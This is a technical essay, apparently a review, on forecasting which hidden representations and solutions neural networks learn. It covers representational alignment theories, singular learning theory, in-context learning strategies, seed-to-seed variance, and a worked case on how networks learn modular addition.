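Training changes only the W matrices. M₁ and M₂ are fixed, invertible matrices that represent the rest of a larger network. The labels are a linear function of the underlying data plus noise that doesn't depend on the input. A second network may have a different depth, width, M₁ and M₂, as long as its layers are wide enough for the task. Its inputs may also have gone through any invertible linear transformation, such as mixing the pixels.

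Ziyin and Chuang (2025) prove in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* that when two networks minimise the entropic loss, without weight decay and in the limit of small steps, every hidden layer of one matches every hidden layer of the other up to rotation and scale. They explain this through the gradient at each layer, which is a product of the incoming activity and the returning error signal. Making the activity larger makes the error signal smaller, and the noise is lowest when the two balance. This balance, together with the requirement to compute the right function, determines the representation except for a rotation. The fixed matrices and the input transformation cancel out.

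In these networks, a first layer should match a last one because the layers between them only rotate and rescale the activity. Layers in a practical network do different jobs, so a forecast that all of them will match would be much less plausible.

Ziyin and colleagues tested the result on MNIST with pairs of six-layer networks, either linear or with tanh units, and multiplied the second network's inputs by a random matrix. They report perfect alignment between every pair of layers, and much weaker alignment between the layers and the input. This is good evidence that the input transformation doesn't matter, even with a nonlinearity and with Adam in place of plain SGD. Because the two networks in each pair had the same design, the experiment provides only weak evidence about architecture.

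They also compared two vision transformers already trained on ImageNet, with 86 million and about 300 million weights. Alignment on 300 images was clearly positive across layers, especially later ones, and slightly higher within a model than between the two. A larger pair gave similar results. But the models shared a basic design and a dataset, and there was no second seed of either one, so the effect of size can't be isolated from these scores. Positive similarity could also have many other explanations.

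### Conditions that break the match

Weight decay favours equal weights across layers, which can conflict with balanced gradients. Suppose two networks must reproduce a pair of independent features (x₁, x₂), with label noise of the same size on each. Network A receives (x₁, x₂) as input and network B receives (x₁, 4x₂). Both have two layers. Up to a rotation, the hidden representations are:

| Selected by | Network A | Network B |
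|---|---|---|
| Gradient noise alone | (x₁, x₂) | 1.71 × (x₁, x₂) |
| Weight decay alone | (x₁, x₂) | (x₁, 2x₂) |

B has to shrink its second input by a factor of 4. Weight decay splits the shrinking between both layers, so x₂ remains stretched by a factor of 2 in the hidden layer. Gradient noise, by contrast, leads to hidden representations with the same shape in both networks. In Ziyin and colleagues' experiments with two-layer networks, alignment under transformed inputs disappeared when weight decay was large, with both SGD and Adam.

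If both networks receive the same inputs, weight decay can help them match. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained linear autoencoders, which compress an input and reconstruct it. Plain gradient descent did not produce matching distances in any of 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size, while weight decay or small initial weights made matches reliable with 4,096 or more examples. The failure of plain gradient descent agrees with a second condition in Ziyin and Chuang's list. With infinitely small steps, plain gradient descent never changes the difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ between neighbouring layers, so the effect of the seed remains.

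The smooth-map theory and the gradient-noise theory make different predictions for network B. Two of its inputs that differ by 1 in x₂ are 4 apart, and their targets are 1 apart, so van Rossem and Saxe's formula gives a hidden distance of 2, which matches the weight-decay row of the table. Their derivation uses infinitely small steps, which removes the noise, so the right forecast depends on whether training lasts long enough for the noise to change the representation. The MNIST results favour the gradient-noise theory, but Arditi and colleagues trained their 16-by-16 matrices for up to two million steps, and a practical training run might stop long before the drift is complete.

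Ziyin and Chuang list several other ways the match can fail. Transforming the labels changes the representation, and so does giving each network data with features of its own. A network may also stop at a saddle point, where the loss is flat but not minimal, or the matching solution may lie in a region so steep that ordinary training steps overshoot it.

The way a network stores its weights can also affect which hidden representation it learns, even when it doesn't change which functions the network can compute. Arditi and colleagues trained two-layer networks with skip connections to reproduce noisy copies of their inputs. A direction with 16 times the label noise was stretched by a factor of 2 in the hidden layer. When they wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices, the networks could still compute the same functions, but the learned weights shrank to zero and the stretching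 should disappear.

Limited or noisy data also reduces the match. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, derive a formula for two identical two-layer linear networks trained on separate samples. Let α be the number of examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and S the ratio of signal to noise. For α above 1, the correlation between what the two networks learn is

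S / (S + 1/(α − 1)).

With S = 4, the correlation was 0.98 at α = 11, 0.80 at α = 2 and 0.29 at α = 1.1. Nonlinear networks and real data showed the same dip near the point where a network can just fit its training set. More accurate networks did not always have more similar representations.

### A checklist before training

| Known before training | Smooth-map theory | Gradient-noise theory |
|---|---|---|
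| Small initial weights | Match | Little lasting effect if the noise has time to act |
| Large initial weights | No match, even between seeds | Little lasting effect if the noise has time to act |
| Weight decay | Not covered | No match if the inputs are transformed differently |
| Depth | Match in later layers of deep networks; unreliable with two layers | Match even if the depths differ |
| Linear transformation of the inputs | No match if relative distances change | Match if the transformation is invertible |
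| Transformation of the labels | No match if relative distances change | Usually no match |
| Features found in only one dataset | Not covered | Usually no match |

Real language models are far from the assumptions of both theories. They are nonlinear, and they are trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) instead of to minimise squared error. Their errors depend on the input because some words are much easier to predict than others, but the theorem requires independence. Developers usually use weight decay and train on different collections of text. If they also divide text into tokens differently, the labels differ.

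The theorem's perfect match would give a CKA score of 1, but Ziyin and Chuang cite about 0.2 for real models. Even the convergence that researchers have measured may be mostly local. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that correcting for model size largely removed the global trend but left agreement about which inputs are neighbours.

Some parts of the gradient-noise theory carry over to transformers. The balance condition applies to any two matrices that affect the loss only through their product, such as the query and key matrices that determine where attention goes. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reports entropic forces under Adam and momentum that seem stronger than those under plain SGD. But balanced gradients in one pair of matrices don't guarantee that two whole models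 will match.

The 2026 tests give mixed results outside the simplest networks. Shi and colleagues recorded their predictions in advance and trained image networks on up to 250,000 pictures. With weight decay and the full dataset, the distances they compared matched in all 96 pairs of runs. Small initial weights helped less than predicted when training used momentum. Without weight decay, the networks agreed on neighbours in all 96 pairs, although the researchers had expected unreliable agreement. These tests also compared different seeds of one design. For two language models with different architectures, the checklist can suggest which training choices make a match more likely, but neither theory yet gives a credible probability.

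## Forecasting which of several possible solutions training will choose

Li and colleagues trained transformers on brackets, and the models could fit the data perfectly either by counting or by checking the nesting. When the candidate solutions can be listed in advance like this, a forecaster only has to predict which one training will reach. Most attempts weigh how well each candidate fits the data against how complex it is.

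### Loss and complexity in one formula

Singular learning theory applies Bayesian statistics to models, such as neural networks, in which many weight settings compute the same function. Every weight setting starts with some prior probability, and each training example shifts probability towards the settings that predict it well. After n examples, the probability of a region of weight space is proportional to e^(−F), where

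F = nL + λ log n

is the region's free energy. L is the lowest average loss in the region, log is the natural logarithm, and the formula leaves out some smaller terms. The local learning coefficient λ measures the solution's complexity.

To define λ, take all the weight settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own, and let vol(ε) be their volume. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give the definition as

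λ = −log₂ [vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)], in the limit of small ε.

λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the gap to the best loss is halved. If a solution has d weights and the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is d/2. It is lower when moving in some directions doesn't change the loss. In the network w₂w₁x from the previous section, the optimal weights form the curve w₂w₁ = 1. Only movement across the curve raises the loss, so λ is ½ instead of 1.

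Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.020 and λ = 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.010 and λ = 100.

| Training examples | F, simple solution | F, complex solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 292 | 1,021 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 2,115 | 2,151 | Simple |
| 104,000 | 2,196 | 2,195 | About even |
| 110,000 | 2,316 | 2,261 | Complex |
| 1,000,000 | 20,138 | 11,382 | Complex |

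The complex solution becomes the favoured one where 0.010n = 90 log n, at about 104,000 examples. The change is very sudden, with odds of e³⁶ to 1 for the simple solution at 100,000 examples and e⁵⁵ to 1 for the complex one at 110,000. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) derives the same kind of switch and calls it a first-order phase transition. Small errors in the inputs to this calculation shift the crossover. If the complex solution's λ were 110, the crossover would be at about 117,000 examples.

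### What the architecture changes

Two architectures trained on the same data have the same n, but they can differ in L and λ, because one may be unable to compute a given solution or may need its weights set more precisely to compute it.

The bracket experiments seem to show both effects. None of the one-layer transformers learned the nesting rule. Weight decay pushed two-layer models towards nesting but one-layer and three-layer models towards counting, so which rule is simpler may depend on depth. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. On the strings where the rules disagree, every LSTM gave the nesting rule's answer more than 60% of the time, and none learned the counting rule. In contrast, 24% of the transformers always followed the counting rule. The LSTMs had about 250,000 weights and the transformers 53,000 to 153,000, so size might explain part of the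 difference.

For some very simple networks, λ follows from the architecture. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, study networks with d inputs, p outputs and one layer of K hidden units that square their input. For a typical solution,

λ = ½ min(K(d + p − 1), p d(d + 1)/2).

Each hidden unit has d + p weights, for d inputs and p outputs, but one direction is free because its input weights can grow while its output weights shrink without changing what the unit contributes to the output. With ten inputs and five outputs, λ is 56 for 8 hidden units and 112 for 16. From 20 units on, it stays at 137.5, because extra units don't let the network compute any new functions. A solution that uses only four of the eight units can have a λ of 28, so a forecaster also needs to know how many units each candidate would use.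 Cullen and colleagues use λ only to rank the solutions, not to predict when training moves from one to another, which depends on the optimiser.

For most networks, nobody has such a formula. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that each type of model generally needs its own mathematical analysis, and that an earlier upper bound was sometimes far from the known value.

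Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025) avoid calculating λ in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*. They write down a few patterns that a layer could learn, such as single units that each specialise in one feature, or a whole layer that amplifies a feature slightly. They then estimate how likely each pattern is in a random network and pick the most likely one that fits the target. This gives a forecast from the width, depth and amount of data, without a trained model. They checked the method on small fully connected and convolutional networks and on attention heads. It predicts how these patterns change with scale, which is much less specific than predicting whether a network will count brackets or check their nesting.

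### Estimating the coefficient from a trained network

In practice, researchers estimate λ by starting at a trained solution w* and adding noise to gradient descent, so that the weights wander nearby. An extra penalty keeps them from drifting away. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ (average loss while wandering − loss at w*),

where β controls the strength of the noise and is usually 1/log n. If the solution has a lot of room around it, the noise raises the loss only a little. With 10,000 examples, nβ is about 1,086, so an average rise of 0.0092 gives λ̂ = 10.

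Estimates of λ are of limited use for forecasting which solution a new architecture will learn, because someone has to train that architecture until it has found both solutions before comparing them. But they can help predict how a change in the data will affect later runs.

Wang and Murfet tested this on the bracket task. In models that had learned each rule, they measured how each training string affected λ. Strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end raised λ for nesting but hardly changed it for counting. They then trained 100 new models on data with more of these strings. On the strings where the rules disagree, the average share of nesting answers fell from 0.31 to 0.004, and all 100 models learned to count. A second set of added strings was meant to raise λ for counting, but it lowered λ for both rules, and by far more for nesting. The average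 share of nesting answers rose to 0.50.

This is good evidence that λ is related to which rule real training finds. But the size of the effect doesn't fit the formula. Both rules have the same loss on the training data, so the odds between them should be roughly n raised to the power of the difference in λ. The training set of Li and colleagues has 200,000 distinct strings, so a difference of 1 would mean odds of 200,000 to 1, and a 70–30 split would need a difference of only 0.07. The second set of strings lowered λ much more for nesting than for counting, yet the models didn't all switch to nesting. So ordinary training probably doesn't sample solutions in proportion to e^(−F).

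Wang and Murfet themselves call the link between gradient descent and the Bayesian probabilities a hypothesis. Whether the theory predicts what gradient descent selects is a central open question, according to *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians.

### Memorising and generalising predictors

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, used the balance between loss and complexity to predict how small transformers do this in three tasks.

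| Task | What the transformer receives | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | Draws from one urn, with replacement | The next ball |
| Linear regression | Inputs and noisy outputs from one linear rule | The next output |
| Classification | Noisy versions of items, with labels | The label of an item that appeared earlier |

In each type of task, the researchers drew D urns, rules or labelled items at random and built all the training sequences from them. They call D the task diversity. A transformer could follow either of two ideal strategies. The memorising predictor assumes that a new sequence comes from one of the D training tasks and infers which one. The generalising predictor assumes that it could come from any task of that kind.

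Suppose training used two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and the prompt shows red, red, blue. The memorising predictor gives the first urn a probability of 0.8, so it predicts red with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The generalising predictor starts with one imaginary ball of each colour and adds the draws, so it predicts red with probability 3/5 = 0.60.

Wurgaft and colleagues model a transformer as a weighted average of the two. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of the memorising predictor are

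η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 (K_M^β − K_G^β).

ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data each one needs. The memorising predictor has to store every training task, so K_M grows with D. The memorising predictor's weight in the average is 1/(1 + e^(−η)). If η is 1, this weight is 0.73 and the predicted probability of red in the example is 0.66.

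Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the transformer generalises. As N grows, the loss advantage of memorising accumulates and the transformer starts to memorise. Higher task diversity delays this change, possibly beyond the end of training.

For each setting, the researchers fitted the three constants α, β and γ, rather than deriving them from theory. They fitted them to the predictions of trained transformers at some combinations of D and N, using checkpoints from 11 training runs, and then predicted the transformers' outputs at the other combinations. They repeated this for 72 maps of task diversity against training time, with different network widths, prompt lengths and numbers of dimensions. The average R² was 0.97 for linear regression, the average rank correlation was 0.97 for balls and urns, and the average agreement was 0.92 for classification. That is a close match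 for a formula with so few fitted constants. The formula also correctly predicted that the time until memorisation takes over would grow faster than in proportion to D, although the last two measured times departed from the predicted curve.

This forecast relies on a pilot run and works well within a single design. It is less informative about a new architecture, because K_M and K_G are the same for every network and only the fitted constants can reflect the design. Widening the layers that process each position separately (the MLP layers) made the transformers memorise more and reduced the fitted β exponentially. A forecaster could perhaps measure β at a few widths and extrapolate to a wider transformer. But the experiments included no other type of network, considered only two strategies, and tested the fit only on sequences from the training tasks.

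### A race between circuits

The balance of loss and complexity may not be the real reason a transformer memorises or generalises. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K ten-state Markov chains, in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. The transformers used four strategies, memorising or generalising with the frequencies of either single states or neighbouring pairs.

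The researchers traced a circuit for each strategy. To generalise from pairs, the transformer used an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads what followed them. To memorise from pairs, it averaged information about all the pairs into a summary that identified the chain, and later layers used this summary to recall the chain's probabilities.

The outcome depended on the number of chains. Below about 94, transformers memorised the chains straight away. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, they developed an induction head first and memorised later. Above 7,000, they should never memorise the chains. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, and another method gave about 5,000.

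Gibson and colleagues explain the first threshold as a race. Whichever circuit starts to predict well first gets more influence on the output, and the other then receives a weaker training signal. To test this, they slowed learning in the attention that the induction head needs, without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they instead sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold. The first result is hard to explain with free energy alone, because slowing a circuit down changes neither its final loss nor its complexity, so both solutions keep the same F even though training now reaches a different one.

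Forecasting the solution near the first threshold therefore requires predicting how fast each circuit forms in a given architecture. The second threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that recalls the probabilities lowered this threshold by a factor of ten.

In the same experiments, when the researchers forced the second attention layer to spread its attention evenly, the transformer could not form an induction head. With a wide enough network and many chains, it still learned to generalise, using the circuit that normally memorises. An architecture without induction heads might therefore match a standard transformer's outputs while using a different circuit.

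### Runs that split between solutions

Gibson and colleagues trained 64 transformers near the threshold of 94 chains, varying only the seed. Some formed an induction head early, and the others hadn't formed one after 50,000 steps. No forecast based only on the architecture and data could have been right about every run.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found similar splits when they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used hundreds of seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. As the models grew, the most common result jumped suddenly from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose gradually. Someone who trained only one model at each size could easily have mistaken this gradual rise for a sharp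 threshold.

Another experiment used Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. Each setting had 80 runs, and each run replaced the final attention layer and output layer with new random weights, then continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions. With 10% exam questions, the runs of the model with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups, one of which hardly ever produced an answer in the right format. The model with 1.5 billion weights learned the format in every run. So an outcome that is random in a small model can become predictable in a larger one, at least for a simple skill and when most of the network is already trained.

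Models with similar losses can still differ in these ways. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 transformers on statements about the relative positions of cities, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. The final losses were within 5% of each other. They then trained each model to find angles between pairs of cities, using examples that never combined the Americas with the rest of the world. On questions that did combine them, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 models reached 0.30.

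It was hard to identify those 15 in advance. Two were among the 27 models with the lowest loss, about what chance would give. Seven were in the top tenth of models ranked by a simple test of their hidden representations before the second round of training. The researchers also combined the initial weights of ten runs with one another's data orders. A run's original performance did not predict how well its initial weights would do with another data order, or how well its data order would do with other initial weights. Li and colleagues likewise found that initial weights and data order mattered about equally for the bracket rule, and that changing either could move the share of nesting answers by more than 90 percentage points.

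Some features of trained models vary less. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that small language models with different seeds developed mostly the same large-scale structure, although the paper does not examine the remaining differences closely. A forecaster may be able to predict that a circuit will form without knowing which rule the model will follow on unfamiliar inputs.

### Forecasting a probability

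When an architecture's runs learn different solutions, the forecast should give each solution a probability. Suppose 30% of the runs learn nesting and the rest learn counting. A forecaster who gives nesting a probability of 0.3 for each run will have an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. One who always predicts counting with certainty will score 0.30, even though counting is the more likely result.

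These probabilities also give a forecast for two architectures. Let a and b be the shares of A models and B models that learn nesting, and assume that all the others count. On strings where the rules disagree, an A model and a B model match with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). The excess disagreement defined in the first section, which subtracts the seed baseline, is then

(a − b)².

If a is 0.3 and b is 0.5, the excess is only 0.04, although the chance of a match is 50%. If architecture B always learns nesting (b = 1) and a is still 0.3, the excess is 0.49 and the chance of a match is 30%.

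Estimating the shares takes more pilot runs than most experiments include. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for an observed share of 30%.

| Pilot runs | Runs that learn nesting | Plausible true share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 20 | 6 | 12% to 54% |
| 100 | 30 | 21% to 40% |
| 400 | 120 | 26% to 35% |

A few runs can show that training has more than one possible outcome, but not how common each outcome is. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights to imitate a larger one, using three to six seeds per setting. Some runs collapsed and others didn't, and the paper reports that it could not determine the rate of collapse.

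Rare solutions are easy to miss. If 5.4% of runs generalise well, as in Yang and Park's experiment, five pilot runs have a 76% chance of including none that do, and it takes about 54 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even if 20 out of 20 runs learn the same rule, the probability of a run learning a different one could still be as high as 14% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit).

Nobody will train 100 copies of a large language model to make a forecast, so the pilot runs have to be small, and the share of runs that reach each solution may change with model size. In the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, one-layer transformers of every width failed on the longer numbers, so a forecaster who ran only one-layer pilots would not have learned that success was possible. With three or more layers, the share of successful runs changed smoothly enough to extrapolate. On a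 fixed budget, training many seeds at a few sizes above the minimum needed for success would probably work better than training one model at each of many sizes.

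## A worked case: networks that learn modular addition

Small networks can learn modular addition perfectly, so two trained networks can give the same answer to every problem and differ only in how they compute it. Researchers have changed their minds more than once about whether different architectures compute the sum the same way.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

Adding two numbers modulo n means adding them as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by n. Modulo 12, 8 + 6 = 2, just as six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. A network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and n − 1 and assigns a score, called a logit, to every possible answer c. Its answer is the c with the highest logit.

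The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information that 3 comes between 2 and 4. In most of the experiments below, it learns an embedding for each symbol, which is a list of numbers that represents it. Training often arranges these embeddings in circles. On a circle of frequency f, the number a has the position

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πf/n.

With n = 12 and f = 1, each number is 30 degrees further around the circle than the last, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60, the position of 2. Other frequencies can work too. With f = 5, each step is 150 degrees, so 8 is at 120 degrees and 6 is at 180. Their sum is 300, which is the position of 2 at this frequency. Trained networks usually use several frequencies and add up the logits from each.

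### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two algorithms that start from these circles. The Clock, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier in a small transformer, adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

It then compares the result with the position of each possible answer, which gives the logit cos w(a + b − c). For 8 + 6, the two starting positions are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). The formulas combine them into (0.5, 0.87), which is at 60 degrees. The logit is 1 for the answer 2, and 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3.

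The Pizza algorithm needs no multiplication. It averages the two positions, which for 8 and 6 gives (−0.75, −0.43). This point is inside the circle, at 210 degrees and 0.87 from the centre. Every pair that adds to 2 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, at either 30 or 210 degrees, and doubling either angle gives 60 degrees. The lines for the different answers divide the disc into slices, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza.

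To double the angle, the network can use absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for a network with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). In the example, this approximation gives the point (0.32, 0.61), at about 63 degrees, and the nearest number is 2. The Pizza's logit is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c).

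The first factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, makes the Pizza unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. With n = 12 and f = 1, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. Zhong and colleagues used n = 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite, and pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another. When they kept only one circle of a Pizza network's embedding, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, while a Clock network with three circles still had 100% accuracy.

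### A sharp boundary between two algorithms

Attention can multiply, because the attention weights depend on the inputs and also multiply them. Zhong and colleagues therefore suspected that the strength of attention determines which algorithm a transformer learns. They replaced each attention weight M with

rM + (1 − r),

where r is the attention rate. At r = 1 the transformer is a standard one, and at r = 0 it simply adds its inputs together. They trained one-layer transformers with random attention rates, first at a width of 128 and then at widths from 32 to 512.

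*The Clock and the Pizza* uses two metrics to classify the trained networks. One of them, gradient symmetricity, is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the two input embeddings, E_a and E_b. In a Pizza network, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the gradients are the same and the score is close to 1. In a Clock network, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the gradients differ and the score is lower.

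Distance irrelevance is the standard deviation of the correct answers' logits among pairs with the same a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation of these logits over all pairs. It is low for a Pizza network because a − b largely determines these logits. A typical constant-attention network had a gradient symmetricity of 99.4% and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, while a typical standard transformer had 33.4% and 0.85.

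At a width of 128, the networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as the attention rate rose. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to switch, and the boundary between the two algorithms was almost a straight line. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the linear layers gain more from extra width than attention does, because each attention weight is still a single number.

Both settings are known before training, so a forecaster could use the boundary to make predictions, but it applies only to networks whose embeddings formed circles. These were 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these for later analysis. Someone who used the boundary to forecast the algorithm of a new three-layer transformer would usually be choosing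 between the wrong two algorithms.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more general algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a calculation modulo n into smaller ones when n is a product of numbers with no common factor. For example, 12 = 3 × 4. The sum 8 + 6 = 14 has remainder 2 when divided by either 3 or 4, and the only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 2, so 8 + 6 equals 2 modulo 12.

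A neuron can do one of the smaller calculations if its frequency divides n. With n = 12 and f = 4, a cosine repeats every three steps, so the neuron responds equally to 2, 5, 8 and 11, which all have remainder 2 when divided by 3. These numbers form a coset. A prime number such as 59 has no factors to use, but a neuron can still respond to a set of numbers that are close together on the circle for its frequency. At frequency 17, 0, 7 and 14 are neighbours because 7 × 17 is 119, one more than two full turns of 59. McCracken and colleagues call these sets approximate cosets. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one approximate coset, and the correct answer is the number that belongs to all of these sets.

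They also prove how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random and adds their Clock-style logits, so that the correct answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, every wrong answer scores lower by more than δm if

m > (2 log n − 2 log(2 − 2ρ)) / (log(π/δ) − 1).

Five frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a margin of at least 10% when n = 59, and nine are enough when n = 5,900. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

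The evidence covers many more designs than the Clock and Pizza experiments did. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and multilayer perceptrons (plain stacks of fully connected layers) with one to four layers. When they replaced the neurons' activity with fitted sine waves, the networks kept their accuracy across most training settings. For later layers of the transformers, they also had to include waves in a + b in the fit. When n was 66, which is not prime, all the architectures tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets, which is consistent with the theory.

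Still, this agreement is at a high level of abstraction. McCracken and colleagues compare it to two programs that both run breadth-first search but store data differently, and they accept that the Clock and Pizza circuits could be very different at a lower level. Because their account covers both circuits, it can't be used to predict which one a network will learn.

### Discs and tori

Much of the same team went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, which argues that the trained Clock and Pizza networks have nearly the same circuit as well. It starts from the activity of first-layer neurons before the ReLU. In a simple neuron, this activity is

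N(a, b) = cos(2πfa/n + φ_L) + cos(2πfb/n + φ_R),

where the phases φ_L and φ_R determine which values of a and b the neuron responds to most strongly. The main theorem concerns all the neurons of one frequency together. It assumes that the two phases have the same distribution, which is plausible because a + b = b + a, and it has two cases.

If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the formula becomes

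cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb).

Every neuron is then a combination of the same two quantities, the coordinates of E_a + E_b. The points for all pairs (a, b) fill a flat disc, which is the Pizza's disc of midpoints at twice the size. If the phases are independent, the neurons are combinations of four quantities: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The points then lie on a torus, the surface of a ring, with one angle for a and another for b. Neither case produces the Clock's circle, on which all pairs with the same sum share a point.

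The experiments used n = 59, which gives 3,481 pairs, and embeddings of 128 numbers. They compared two transformers, one with constant attention and one with learned attention, and two perceptrons, one that added the two embeddings and one that joined them end to end. The table gives the share of variance explained by the principal components of the neurons' activity at one frequency.

| Design | Principal components | Shape |
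|---|---|---|
| Perceptron that adds | Two explain over 99% | Disc |
| Constant attention (Pizza) | Two explain over 99% | Disc |
| Learned attention (Clock) | Two explain over 99% | Disc |
| Perceptron that concatenates | Four explain about 25% each | Torus |

Zhong and colleagues published the trained Clock and Pizza networks used in this comparison. The variance alone doesn't rule out the Clock, since a circle also needs only two components. The shape is better evidence, because the Clock network's points spread over a disc and its neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close together.

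To check that these networks were typical, the team trained hundreds more and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. If a neuron's phases are equal, it responds most strongly when a = b. In both kinds of transformer, most neurons responded most strongly at or near a = b, while the strongest responses in the concatenating perceptron were spread widely across pairs. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, the transformers were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, and both were at least 0.17 from the concatenating perceptron.

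The case against the Clock is strong for the first layer, but the two transformers are not identical. When the team recalculated gradient symmetricity over every combination of a, b and c, the same kind of distance between the two transformers was 0.78, compared with 1.24 to 1.35 between either of them and the concatenating perceptron. That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the transformers are very close under all metrics. The paper also reports that a few neurons in the learned-attention networks contain a wave in a + b, so attention seems to do a little of the Clock's multiplication.

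The concatenating perceptron looks the most like a Clock on both of Zhong and colleagues' metrics, even though it has no attention. The metrics mostly detect whether a neuron's two phases are equal.

The paper still counts the torus as support for universality, because projecting the torus onto two dimensions gives the disc. But the projection loses information. Pairs of opposite numbers all end up at the centre of the disc, whereas on the torus they stay apart, so a disc network should be less confident about nearly opposite numbers. Whether that counts as a different solution depends on the level of sameness:

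| Compared on | Constant and learned attention | Adding and concatenating |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Same | Same |
| Abstract algorithm | Same | Same |
| Shape in the first layer | Nearly the same | Different |
| Gradient symmetricity | Clearly different | Near opposite extremes |

### Which frequencies a network learns, and in what order

None of these accounts predicts which frequencies a network will use. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, have a theory that does, for two-layer networks that start with very small weights. At first every neuron is dormant, with too little weight to affect the output. Training then alternates between two steps:

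1. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction that maximises its utility, which is the average product of its output and the network's remaining error. The first neuron to accumulate enough utility grows quickly and becomes active.
2. The active neurons adjust together until they have reduced the loss as far as they can. This changes the remaining error, and so the utility of the neurons that are still dormant.

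The loss therefore falls in a series of steps, with a long plateau before each one.

For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues use networks whose hidden units square their input. They represent the number 0 by a fixed list x of n values and the number a by the same list shifted by a places. The magnitude of the Fourier coefficient x̂[k] measures how strongly frequency k is present in x. The highest utility a neuron can reach by specialising in frequency k is proportional to |x̂[k]|³, so the network should learn the frequencies in order from the largest coefficient to the smallest. Learning frequency k lowers the loss by |x̂[k]|²/n.

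In the example, n is 20 and x contains three frequencies, with coefficients of 10 for frequency 1, 5 for frequency 3 and 2.5 for frequency 5. A neuron can gain eight times as much utility from frequency 1 as from frequency 3. The theory predicts that the loss will start at 6.56 and fall to 1.56, then 0.31, then zero. A network with 18 hidden neurons learned frequency 1 first, then 3, then 5, and its training closely followed the theory's predictions.

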